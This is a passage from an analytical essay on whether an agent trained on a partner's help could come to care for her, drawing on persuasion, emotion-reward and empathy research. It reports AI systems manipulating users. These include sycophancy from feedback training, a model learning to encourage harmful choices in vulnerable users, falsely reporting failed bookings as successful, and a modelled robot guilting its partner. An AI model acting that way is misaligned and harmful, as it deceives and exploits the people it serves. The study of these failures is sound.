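The best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It compared the language model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation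 by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

This is convincing evidence that a machine's choice of words can change what people do, and that a machine can be better at this than professional canvassers. It is weaker evidence for the proposal, because the model had not learned its approach from who donated. The researchers instructed it to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier study. The money also went to a charity rather than to the model, and the participants were strangers to it. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers. Each person had only one conversation, so we can't tell from this study how someone's willingness to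 help would change if the same machine asked every evening.

Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but this may not explain why it raised more. They also rated it higher on nearly everything else, perhaps only because it had convinced them. In companion experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters whom the researchers had coached. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. These findings may not carry over to donations, since earlier work had found that conversations dense with information were less effective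 at getting people to act.

In the political experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. If requests for help work the same way, a robot rewarded for persuasion will not learn to be truthful from its partner's responses.

### Rewarding a model for a simulated user's feelings

The studies so far either fix the agent's wording or, with the mail robot, let the agent learn only when to ask. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent learn what to say, in simulation, by training a language model on the effect of its own sentences. RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards.

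A second language model plays the user. It receives a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, and it opens by describing a problem, such as a colleague's baffling attitude. The model in training replies. The simulated user then reasons about how that reply would make such a person feel, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message to match the new mood. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, but ends early if the simulated user reaches its emotional goal or the score falls to zero. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that led to high scores.

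Wang and colleagues at Tencent started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, played the user in 500 scenarios ranging from academic stress to quarrels. In the training prompt, the researchers told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. In one version, the model also had to write out its thoughts before each reply.

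On a test of similar simulated conversations, that version's average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest commercial models. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very low mood fell from 76% to 9%. Without the written thoughts, the score reached only 61.7. The model lost little of its ability in mathematics. Replies that addressed what the user seemed to feel underneath became more than eight times as frequent, praise also became more common, and advice stayed rare.

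Wang and colleagues built a harder simulated user that revealed less of its feelings and was less receptive to what the model tried. Models trained with it ended up worse than those trained with the easier user, even when tested with the harder one, where the scores were 44.7 and 59.6. They suggest that a reserved user gives a beginner too little feedback to learn from. If so, a robot whose partner shows little feeling and seldom helps may never learn much about her, however much it needs her.

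How much the high scores mean is less clear. DeepSeek-V3 played the user by default in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. The score also rose in simulated small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1, but DeepSeek-V3 was the default user there too. The researchers say the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is some reassurance. But no real person talked to the trained model in these experiments, and language models made the further judgements about its depth and insight. The rewards are "verifiable" in the sense that one can trace the reasoning behind each score, but nobody can check the score against a feeling, because the simulated user had none. Wang and colleagues go beyond what they measured when they call the result "genuine empathy".

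RLVER shows that, in simulation, an agent can learn what to say from its effect on a partner whose state it has to infer. It does not test whether the agent can learn to get help, because the model needs nothing from the user and is rewarded for the user's mood. In the worked example, guilt gets the door open, so a reward for help favours reproach, whereas a reward for the partner's mood would count against it from the first round. However, rewarding mood can also teach the model to say whatever pleases, and the rise in praise may be an early sign of this. Each conversation also starts afresh with a new user, so the model never has to deal with someone affected by what it said in an earlier conversation.

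In *Echo-N1*, a report from the company NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to differences between users, noting that a reply that feels natural to an expressive person may seem intrusive to a reserved one. They had a language model infer each user's preferences from the conversation and grade possible replies from that user's point of view, then trained a reward model on the grades. Their system earns a reward when the reward model rates its reply above a reference answer. This standard is more personal than a general idea of kindness, but the system learns from a model's judgment of its words rather than from what the partner does after hearing them.

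None of these studies tests the whole proposal. The mail robot dealt with real people who could refuse to help, but it had only one way of asking. The model in RLVER could choose its own words, but there was nobody to refuse it. An experiment could combine the two by letting a language model choose the mail robot's words, rewarding it only for getting help, and having the same players return for several weeks. The players would also need a way to show how they felt, so that the model could learn to recognize their feelings. The model would probably try to make some players feel guilty, so the experimenters would have to get the players' consent to that beforehand.

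## Whether a useful partner comes to be valued for their own sake

A robot that has learned which words get doors opened has a reason to keep its partner in a good mood. Someone who hopes that it would also come to care about her could argue from four premises:

1. Help brings the agent reward.
2. Whether the partner helps depends on the state she is in.
3. So her good states acquire value for the agent.
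4. That value outlasts her usefulness.

If all four are true, an agent that at first sought open doors ends up valuing its partner's good for its own sake. The argument is attractive because many human attachments seem to develop this way. Two neighbours who started sharing the school run to save petrol may still visit each other thirty years later.

The first two premises are true of the cleaning robot by design, and the third follows from how value functions work. But the value its partner's ease acquires this way is only a forecast of reward. Nothing in the first three premises gives the robot a reason to prefer her ease once it no longer leads to clean floors, so any final value has to come from the fourth.

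The third premise also doesn't guarantee that a robot will value what is good for its partner, because any state of hers that predicts help will acquire value, including guilt. If a robot gets its partner to open doors by reproaching her, it will come to predict more reward when she looks guilty than when she looks content. If the fourth premise held for this robot, it would keep favouring her guilt after she could no longer help. The argument therefore works only for a partner who is most helpful when she is doing well.

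### The last request

The three-round example shows what difference it would make if the robot valued its partner for her own sake. A robot that learns only to get help does best by being considerate twice, then making her feel guilty with a reproach in the last round. This gets it help 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.80 = 2.20 times on average, compared with 2.10 if it is considerate throughout. An opening reproach could get no more than 2.20, and it risks causing a grudge that spoils later requests.

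A robot seldom knows which request will be its last, and this uncertainty should make it somewhat less willing to reproach its partner. Suppose that a reproach raises the chance of getting help now by 0.10 but lowers the chance for every later considerate request by 0.05. Holding back then gets the robot more help only if it expects to make more than two further requests. A robot that overhears its partner arranging to move into a nursing home may expect fewer than that. Understanding her better would only let it notice sooner that consideration no longer gets it more help, possibly when she badly needs that consideration.

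Now suppose the designer adds the partner's welfare to the robot's reward. Each round counts as +0.1 for her if the robot is considerate and −0.4 if it reproaches her, and the designer multiplies these numbers by a weight, *w*. In the last round, being considerate is worth 0.70 + 0.1*w* to the robot, and reproaching her is worth 0.80 − 0.4*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.2, and above that the robot stays considerate to the end. The same threshold applies to a delivery robot that asks strangers on the street for help, because it asks each stranger only once, which makes every request a last round.

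Any *w* above zero means the agent values her welfare at least partly for its own sake, but a *w* of 0.05 would not prevent the last reproach. If reproach worked with probability 0.95 instead of 0.80, *w* would have to exceed 0.5 to prevent it. A partner therefore needs to know how much weight the agent gives her welfare, as well as whether it gives any.

The value the robot already places on her ease cannot serve as *w*, because it is a prediction of further help, and in the last round there is no further help to predict. A designer could add *w* directly, or make the robot's distress depend on hers. The four-premise argument is more ambitious because it implies that *w* could arise from a history of being helped, without anyone adding it.

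### When the help stops

In psychology, extinction is the fading of a learned response after the reward ends. A dog that has learned that food follows a bell will salivate when it hears the bell. If the bell keeps ringing but no food comes, the dog salivates less and less.

The learning rule for value functions has the same effect. Suppose the partner breaks both wrists, and the robot goes on asking her every evening and getting nothing. With α at 0.5, its forecast for the evenings when she is at ease halves each time, from the earlier figure of 0.72 to 0.36 to 0.18, and drops below 0.01 after seven such evenings. With α at 0.05, that takes 84 evenings. The slower robot might go on cheering her up for weeks only because it is slow to correct its forecast, and a visitor could easily mistake this for devotion. A test of the fourth premise therefore has to last longer than the agent takes to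 learn.

A robot that plans ahead could stop valuing her ease even sooner. If it has a model of how doors work and knows that she can't turn a handle with broken wrists, it can calculate on the first evening that her ease will no longer help get the back room cleaned.

### Learning to value another's happiness

A history of reward can change what people will give up for someone else. Zhang and Hackel (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, ran four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched a cartoon character have ordinary good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. Some participants gained when the character was happy, and others gained when it was unhappy.

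The researchers then showed participants the same character in new situations. Those who had profited from its happiness reported more empathic feelings towards it. Zhang and Hackel conclude that people can attach value to another's state of mind, not only to a cue such as a smile. In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an account of the research written for Zhang and Hackel's university, Wachtel adds that these participants also worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions.

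In the final experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes they lost points by choosing a gift it liked. Those who had learned to associate its happiness with reward were more likely to choose that gift anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another. This result is the most relevant to the fourth premise, because someone who valued the character's happiness only as a sign of future gains would have had no reason to give up points for it.

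How far the result supports the premise depends on how long the value lasts. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle" and reports that it remained after the rewards stopped, but doesn't say for how long. A robot with α at 0.05 would also pass a test given in the first few evenings after the accident. Some of the difference between the two groups may also come from people who learned to resent a character whose happiness cost them money. Finally, the participants were adults who presumably already cared about other people. The pairing may only have directed that concern towards the character, and a help-only learner has no concern to direct.

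Simpler experiments support the third premise but not the fourth. In *Autistic Traits Moderate the Impact of Reward Learning on Social Behaviour*, participants who showed stronger reward conditioning to a face also threw more balls to that face in a game. Throwing someone a ball may show a preference for their company, but it doesn't require concern for how they are doing.

### Helping and being helped

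*Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) tests something close to the whole argument in people outside the laboratory. The hypothesis is that people with less money face more hardship, help others partly to secure help for themselves later, and become more concerned for others as they keep helping.

The results only partly support this. In the first study, of 513 people, wealthier participants reported less concern, and their having faced fewer challenges and helped less statistically accounted for the difference. The second study measured helping monthly over a year among 915 people and found the same pattern only among those who helped less overall. Among those who helped more, further helping led to lower concern. A third study, which surveyed 500 people twice, again found the pattern only at low levels of helping. People who help a great deal may be exhausted,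 though the surveys do not establish that.

The robot also differs from the people whose concern grew, because it receives help and they were giving it. Guevara Beltran's 2023 dissertation, *Helping in Times of Need Increases Dispositional Empathic Concern Over Time*, appears to use the same survey as the second study and analyses giving and receiving help separately. Giving help during the first eleven months predicted slightly higher concern in month twelve (standardized coefficient 0.13, among the 181 people with complete data). Giving help in later months did not predict concern at the end of the second year. Receiving help did not predict greater concern at either point, and the estimate for the first year was slightly negative.

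If people are a guide, the partner is more likely to grow fond of the robot than the robot is to start caring about her. Even that conclusion is generous, because the questionnaire measured tender feelings towards less fortunate people in general, so it could not show whether any one person had come to matter more.

### Why human affection might last

People stay attached to friends who can no longer do anything for them, for several possible reasons. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* distinguishes three kinds of helpful behaviour. Goal-directed kindness is done for a result and stops when it no longer brings that result. Habitual kindness, formed by repetition, continues for a time even without the result. In the Pavlovian kind, a cue such as a smiling face directly prompts a friendly response, and the review cites experiments in which smiles increased cooperation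 between people who would interact only once. Habits and Pavlovian responses can outlast a partner's usefulness, but they can also fade.

A simpler explanation for why people keep valuing a friend who can no longer help them as he used to is that friends are usually useful in more than one way. A man who can no longer drive his neighbour to work may still tell good jokes, so his neighbour still enjoys seeing him. An agent rewarded only by practical help would get nothing from the jokes.

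*Social drives 1* suggests a third possibility, that people have a "compassion / spite circuit", which produces rewards in response to other people and has an innate setting for whether someone counts as a friend or an enemy. If years of help move the helper into the friend category, the helper's happiness might continue to be rewarding after the help ends, so the value would not undergo extinction.

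This proposal is speculative, but it would explain why affection can last through a friend's long illness, while a dog stops responding to a bell after many rings without food. It would also undermine the analogy between people and robots. People would already have something like *w*, and usefulness would help determine who receives it. The neighbours who shared a school run would then be poor evidence that a history of help is enough, because the robot has that history but lacks the circuit.

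### Whether a trained network would keep the value

A machine can avoid extinction altogether if it stops learning. Developers commonly train a neural network and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before releasing it. A network with fixed weights cannot correct its forecasts. If every partner in training could open doors, nothing in the training distinguished a partner who was at ease from one who was at ease and could help. The network might treat the two alike and keep cheering up a partner with broken wrists indefinitely.

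This is the most favourable case for the fourth premise, and the partner might be glad of it. But the same network would keep favouring an open back-room door after someone else had taken over the cleaning. Its persistence would also depend on training having left out partners who were unable to help, because reward would otherwise have favoured a network that could identify them and spent no effort on them.

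### Training on people's reactions

Developers have not built a robot like this one, but they have trained language models on users' reactions, with discouraging results. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

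OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

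We can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once. But it does show that people can approve of a system that is bad for them, so a system that learns to value their approval has not necessarily learned to value their good. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, just as counting later rounds makes the cleaning robot more considerate in every round but the last.

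Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta made a cleaner comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how heavily training rewarded a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a reply. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version rewarded most heavily received 28% more hearts than the version with no such reward, and the one in between received 9.7% more. Both rewarded versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

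The most visible change was a more "bubbly" tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often used the heart to close a conversation warmly. The model had learned to produce words that tended to come just before a heart, which could increase the number of hearts without making anyone better off.

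Both companies pooled the reactions of many people, so their models were more like the manufacturer that installs the best first-evening phrase in every home than like a robot that lives with one partner for years. They are weak evidence of what a robot would learn from a long relationship.

An older experiment comes closer to testing the fourth premise. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users facing temptations such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but the researchers made 2% reward the model for encouraging whatever those users wanted to do. The model learned to recognize these users from what it had read about them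 and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else appropriately.

The model had given sound advice before this training, and sound advice still earned good ratings from 98% of users. But the model stopped giving it to the few users who didn't rate it well. This is evidence against the idea that good treatment of people becomes independent of reward once it has been rewarded often enough. The evidence is not decisive, because those few users were part of the training. A partner who becomes useless only after training ends would be a new case for the network, which might still treat her well out of something like habit.

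Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's reply. For the same reason, a robot's private notes about its partner's welfare would be weak evidence that her welfare affected its choices.

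The experiment used only simulated users, who are imperfect substitutes for real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the model is more sycophantic than the user when the user is real, but less so when the user is simulated. Training on simulated reactions could therefore exaggerate how readily people reward flattery. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users who reward harmful advice would be enough to cause the problem, which seems right if a model can identify them.

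In a different experiment, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related effect when they trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, often from a low starting point. One model misrepresented the product in 0.9% of its sales pitches before training and in up to 1.4% afterwards. The two exceptions came from the other model, whose social media posts contained less disinformation after training. In a separate test, real people preferred the product descriptions that this second model wrote after training to its original ones 56% of the time, so its gain in persuasiveness, at least, extended to real people.

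Forbidding one bad behaviour can lead a model to adopt another. In a simulated booking service studied by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Similarly, if a designer banned reproaches from the cleaning robot, it might start to wait outside the shut door and sigh, because with *w* still at zero it would have no reason not to sigh if that got the door opened.

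## Whether what an agent values for itself extends to others

The values the robot already has for itself might lead it to care about its partner's welfare for her own sake, even if a history of being helped does not. The robot has learned that some conditions, such as being stuck or running out of power, are bad for it. If it also disliked these conditions when others were in them, it would have a reason to help its partner even when she could do nothing in return.

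Beren Millidge argued in the 2023 essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that what an agent values for itself should extend to others without anyone designing it to. Steven Byrnes quotes the central passage in *Against empathy-by-default* and calls the reasoning "really obviously flawed". Both are writing about how brains learn and what that implies for AI.

### The argument for empathy by default

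Millidge starts from the fact that an agent experiences only a few of the situations it might meet and has to estimate how rewarding the others would be. It does this with a reward model, which learns from the rewards the agent has received and makes forecasts from the agent's internal description of a situation. Millidge expects these descriptions to reuse concepts, because learning "stuck" separately for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and data. So "I am stuck" and "she is stuck" will have similar descriptions. If the reward model also gives similar forecasts for similar descriptions, its forecast when she is stuck will resemble its forecast when the agent is stuck, even though it has learned only from the agent's own outcomes. The same argument applies to the value function, which forecasts reward further ahead.

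For example, suppose the robot describes a flat battery with two features, one that is on when any battery is flat and one that is on only when the battery is its own. Its forecast is the sum of the weights of whichever features are on, and both weights start at 0. The robot's own battery then goes flat, an outcome worth −1 to it. With α at 0.5, the learning rule moves each weight to −0.5, so the robot now correctly forecasts −1 for its own flat battery. The next day, the battery in its partner's hearing aid dies. Only the shared feature is on, so the robot forecasts −0.5, half as bad as a flat battery of its own, even though it has never lost anything through a flat hearing aid.

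Millidge predicts from this that empathy should come in degrees and be stronger towards those who resemble us, and he cites research in which people's empathy for other species falls with evolutionary distance. He also predicts that empathy should be common among animals that learn in this way. Rats, for instance, will refuse to pull a lever that brings them food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit his account, but an evolved instinct to protect relatives and companions would explain them equally well.

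The account does not apply to every agent that understands others. An ideal planner that could look up the true reward of any situation would not need a reward model, so it would not overgeneralise. In Millidge's view, it could simulate a person's mind perfectly and still be indifferent to her distress.

People empathize more with some people than with others, which Millidge attributes to context. He describes a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded empathically to members of both groups. Their response to the other group was then suppressed, while their response to their own group grew. Evolution could not have specified in advance who the other group would be, so he infers that people learn whom to exclude. This helps explain how empathy and cruelty can both be widespread. But a robot with the same ability might learn to suppress its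 response to its human partner whenever that response interfered with cleaning the floors.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes objects that brains are good at giving different values to similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta. The difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it is larger still, because only eating it relieves one's hunger. A world model good enough to make useful predictions must represent that difference, and the reward model can then learn from it. Each time the friend eats and the observer tastes nothing, the reward model's forecast is wrong and learning corrects it.

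The same thing happens to the robot if her hearing aid and its own battery alternately go flat. Her flat hearing aid does the robot no harm, so the shared weight rises from −0.5 to −0.25. When the robot's own battery goes flat, the result is worse than it forecast, and the correction lowers the shared weight to −0.375 and the other weight to −0.625. Each pair shrinks the shared weight by a quarter. After 14 pairs, the robot's forecast for her hearing aid is within 0.01 of zero, and its forecast for its own battery is still correct.

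For a partner, this is in one way worse than extinction. Extinction begins only when she stops being useful, whereas this correction begins the first time the robot sees her in trouble and loses nothing by it. Freezing the network's weights after training would preserve any remaining spillover, but there would probably be little left, since most training environments are full of other agents whose troubles do the learner no harm.

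Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes being hugged might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, before learning that it feels nothing when that happens. He also concedes that some overlap is permanent, because thinking about Ahmed's happiness and thinking about one's own both use the concept of happiness. He denies only that the shared concept leads to a shared motive.

### What the replies leave in dispute

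The best evidence against Byrnes is that adults still have empathy, although they have had decades to unlearn it. Many people flinch when they see someone punched hard in the stomach. Byrnes replies that a needless flinch does very little harm and failing to protect the stomach can do a lot, so fifty false alarms are worth accepting for one timely warning. He also thinks far more of the brain is devoted to judging whether a plan is good than to deciding when to flinch. If he is right, flinching is a poor guide to what people will do for each other.

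One commenter on his essay argued for the same conclusion on different grounds. People predict one another by simulating them with their own minds, and a simulated pain might itself be slightly painful. Another commenter replied with the example of a player who snatches a win from a stronger opponent, vividly imagines the opponent's dismay, and chuckles. Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other by default, but the example shows that accurately simulating someone's distress can produce pleasure instead.

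A more modest reading of Millidge is that only the potential for empathy arises on its own. The spillover fades unless something preserves it, but a small addition might be enough. Millidge suggested one, a mechanism that detects when the response has been triggered, checks whether the other is a friend or an enemy, and delivers real reward or punishment accordingly. If the robot lost 0.5 whenever its partner's hearing aid died, its forecast of −0.5 would be right, so it would not fade. The value would then come from the mechanism, and the overlap would only help it detect the partner's trouble. This mechanism is close to the innate circuit proposed in *Social drives 1*.

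Others in the discussion suggested that nothing needs to be added when people depend on each other so heavily that another person's well-being usually predicts their own. That may be true, but it makes the proposal about usefulness again.

The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Millidge agrees that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, and he offers it as a first signal that designers could strengthen, not as a solution. They still disagree about how much of human empathy the overlap explains, and neither has identified the mechanism that sustains it in adults. Byrnes has the better argument about the robot, because a robot that learns accurately from its own rewards will stop caring about her hearing aid unless somebody gives it a reason to keep caring.

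### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Designers can supply that reason. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an early version by adding a step to deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network learns Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Their agent learns this function from its own rewards in the usual way. It also constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and asks its own Q-function how good that state would be. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict a mixture of the two:

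target = β[*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a*)] + (1 − β)γ max Q(*s′* with places swapped, *a*)

Each maximum is over the actions available next. The parameter β sets how selfish the agent is. When β is 1, the agent is an ordinary learner, and when β is 0, it cares only about what it believes is the other's reward.

In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat disappeared, which removed the only danger to the robot, so selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. A conventional learner that lost 100 points for each harmed cat also learned to spare it, but its designers had to think of the cat in advance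 to include that penalty.

The second test put a robot and a human character, who also moved at random, among nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1.0, their second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4. If it took five and left four, it would get 4.0 and the human 3.4, raising the total to 7.4. Robots with lower β left more batteries behind. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot got less than the human.

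Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to this design because the agent never predicts that it will lose anything if the cat is injured. It estimates what it would lose in the cat's position, and that estimate can be perfectly accurate. The cat's fate affects the agent's choices only because the designers gave this estimate a weight of 1 − β, which plays the same role as *w* in the last request. The experiments show that an agent can use its values for itself to infer what might be good or bad for another, but not that those values can supply the weight.

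The tests were also very simple. The program gave the robot the other agent's location, even when the cat was out of sight, and built the swapped view for it. Bussmann and colleagues hoped that later agents would learn to do this themselves.

### One symbol for doing and seeing

Under the mirror symbol hypothesis, an agent might connect another's situation to its own without a program that swaps their places. The hypothesis is named after mirror neurons, cells first found in macaque monkeys that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. In *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) describe an agent whose symbols get their meaning from the states of its own sensors and motors, unlike a language model that learns only how words relate to other words. The agent would use one symbol for closing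 its own gripper and for seeing a hand close. Hunger and pain would be quantities it tries to keep low. When it saw its partner wince, its symbol for pain would connect the wince to its own experience of being hurt.

However, an agent that had only the shared symbol might protect its own gripper when its partner cut her hand. It also needs a way to tell whose pain the symbol refers to.

Later work that draws on Bennett's ideas separates what an agent does from what it merely observes. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives the example of Bob, who notices that it rains whenever he sees a raincoat and concludes that a raincoat makes rain certain. The rule works for raincoats he happens to see but fails if he takes one out of the cupboard himself, so he has to represent his own interventions separately. In the same way, an agent that tracks which movements it caused can tell its own grasp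 from someone else's.

That works less well for pain, which an agent usually feels without having done anything. *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence* (2023) attributes the difference to private sensors, such as those for heartbeat, temperature and touch, which measure only the agent's own body. If the robot could read its partner's sensors as easily as its own, representing her state would be almost the same as representing its own.

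This requirement creates a difficulty for the whole proposal. The robot has to know whose trouble it is in order to go to her and not to its charging dock, but the feature it uses to tell them apart also let its reward model learn to ignore her hearing aid. The more clearly it separates her pain from its own, the more easily learning can remove the spillover. Bennett and Maruyama can avoid this if the agent's reward depends directly on the shared symbol, so that seeing her pain lowers its reward, but then her pain would count because the designer chose to make it count.

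### Looking for mirror neurons in a small network

Wyrick (2025) looked for this kind of overlap in artificial networks in a University of Bath master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*. The task was a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross a strip of ground 32 spaces wide. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or the other character gives it energy. The world scrolls forward only if both keep moving. The network plays Frog and chooses to hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces, or help Toad, which uses one unit of Frog's energy and gives Toad two.

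Wyrick generated about six million game positions, wrote a function that labelled each with roughly the best action, and trained small networks to reproduce the labels, without using rewards. The study covered 50 configurations and more than 3,500 snapshots taken during training.

To measure mirroring, Wyrick took each neuron's average activity when neither character was stuck and calculated how much it rose when only Frog was stuck and when only Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two increases, so a neuron that responds to only one character scores little or nothing. The network's index is the average score of all its neurons. In one network that chose the labelled action 92% of the time, four of the 17 neurons in the first layer looked like mirror neurons. The activity of one of these rose from 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was stuck and by somewhat more when Frog was, so its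 score was about 0.037.

These neurons may only be detecting the number that marks a stuck character. The game marks a hopping Frog with a 4 and a hopping Toad with a 5, but it marks either character with a 9 when it is stuck. A neuron that only detected a 9 would respond to both characters, and more strongly when both were stuck, as these four did. Wyrick used the shared label on purpose, so that the network would sometimes be unsure which character it was, but this means the input already represented the two characters the same way when they were stuck.

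The index peaked early in training and then declined while the network kept improving. Wyrick suggests that shared representations are most useful when a network has just become competent and still needs to be flexible. On Byrnes's account of learning, the network may instead lump the two characters together at first and separate them as it learns that they call for different actions. But his argument was about motives, and he expected the shared concepts themselves to last.

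The connections between neurons are more informative than the index. All four mirror-like neurons fed a second-layer neuron that mainly triggered the leap, which takes Frog away from rough ground. One route to helping used only neurons that responded differently to Frog and Toad, and a second combined both kinds but took its strongest input from a neuron that responded mostly to Toad's distress. In this network, distress signals that didn't distinguish Frog from Toad mainly made Frog save itself, while helping depended on identifying Toad as the one in trouble. Asada's frightened mouse and the robot that retreats to its dock have the same problem.

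Wyrick describes the mixed route as a functional basis for affective empathy. It may be a basis for something like vicarious affect, but it falls well short of concern. The network helps because it was trained on labels that marked helping as the best move, and helping was marked best because a stuck Toad holds Frog up. A better test would be to let the world scroll on without Toad, relabel the positions by what was then best for Frog, and continue the training. If the network stopped helping while its mirror-like neurons stayed active, the shared representation would not be enough to keep it helping Toad.

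Large language models also seem to use the same concepts for different individuals while tracking whose state is whose. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, that apply across many contexts. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and its representations for the current speaker overlap with those for characters in stories. Strengthening such representations changes the model's preferences. These findings support Millidge's claim that efficient learners reuse concepts for different individuals, but they do not show whether a user's sadness has any value, good or bad, to the model.

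### A partner with different needs

Even if the agent's values carried over to its partner, they might be the wrong ones for her. Suppose the cleaning robot's motors tend to overheat, so it has learned to value cool rooms. It finds its partner reading in an armchair at 22 degrees, imagines itself in her place, and turns the thermostat down to 14. She would have been better off with a selfish robot, which would have left the thermostat alone. Lowering β worsens the problem by making the robot go to more trouble to keep her cold.

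Bussmann and colleagues recognise the problem. Their agent treats others as it would want to be treated, but a robot benefits from being plugged into a wall and a cat does not. They expect physical damage to be bad for most agents with bodies, whereas even two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. One remedy they mention is to extend only the agent's dislikes to others. This would stop the robot from imposing what it likes on its partner, but it would still try to keep her away from warmth that she enjoys and it dislikes.

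The better remedy is to treat others as *they* want to be treated, which requires learning what they want. The robot could infer this from what its partner does, such as turning the heating back up, or she could tell it when it has made things worse. But once the robot has learned her preferences from her, it no longer needs to rely on its own experience to know what is good for her. It still needs a reason to act on what it has learned, and its liking for cool rooms does not provide one.

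Similarity also matters in the default version of the argument. Millidge predicts that an agent will respond most strongly to those whose states most resemble its own. If so, a delivery robot would respond more readily to another robot stuck at a kerb than to a pedestrian who has just had bad news.

### An agent with no needs of its own

A chatbot has no motors to overheat and no battery to run down. Developers may have trained it by rewarding answers that people rated highly, so that it learned to value good ratings. If it extended that value to others, it would want their writing to be well received too. Someone drafting a job application might welcome this, but it has no obvious relevance to a user whose father has just died.

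Millidge hopes that training on human writing will give an AI concepts close enough to ours for its values to carry over. He also has doubts, because such a system may run across a data centre without a body and, unlike a brain, can be copied. The larger difficulty is that similar concepts can transfer value only if the AI already values something. A model can learn from novels that losing a parent is like losing a home, and represent the two almost identically, without ever having lost anything that counted in its training.

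A designer could give the agent needs of its own, such as Bennett and Maruyama's hunger and pain, or a delicate skin to protect, which Man and Damasio's proposal might lead to. The agent could then generalise from its own needs to its partner's, but only as far as the two were alike. A robot with a battery and a skin that can tear might come to dislike it when its partner lost power at home or fell. If she sat crying over a letter, it would still have no experience of its own from which to understand what was wrong.

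## Making the partner's state part of the agent's own

A designer can use coupling to make the partner's distress matter to the robot directly, without waiting for the robot to generalise from its own. Coupling adds a fraction of the partner's distress to the robot's. The designer chooses this fraction, called the weight of the coupling.

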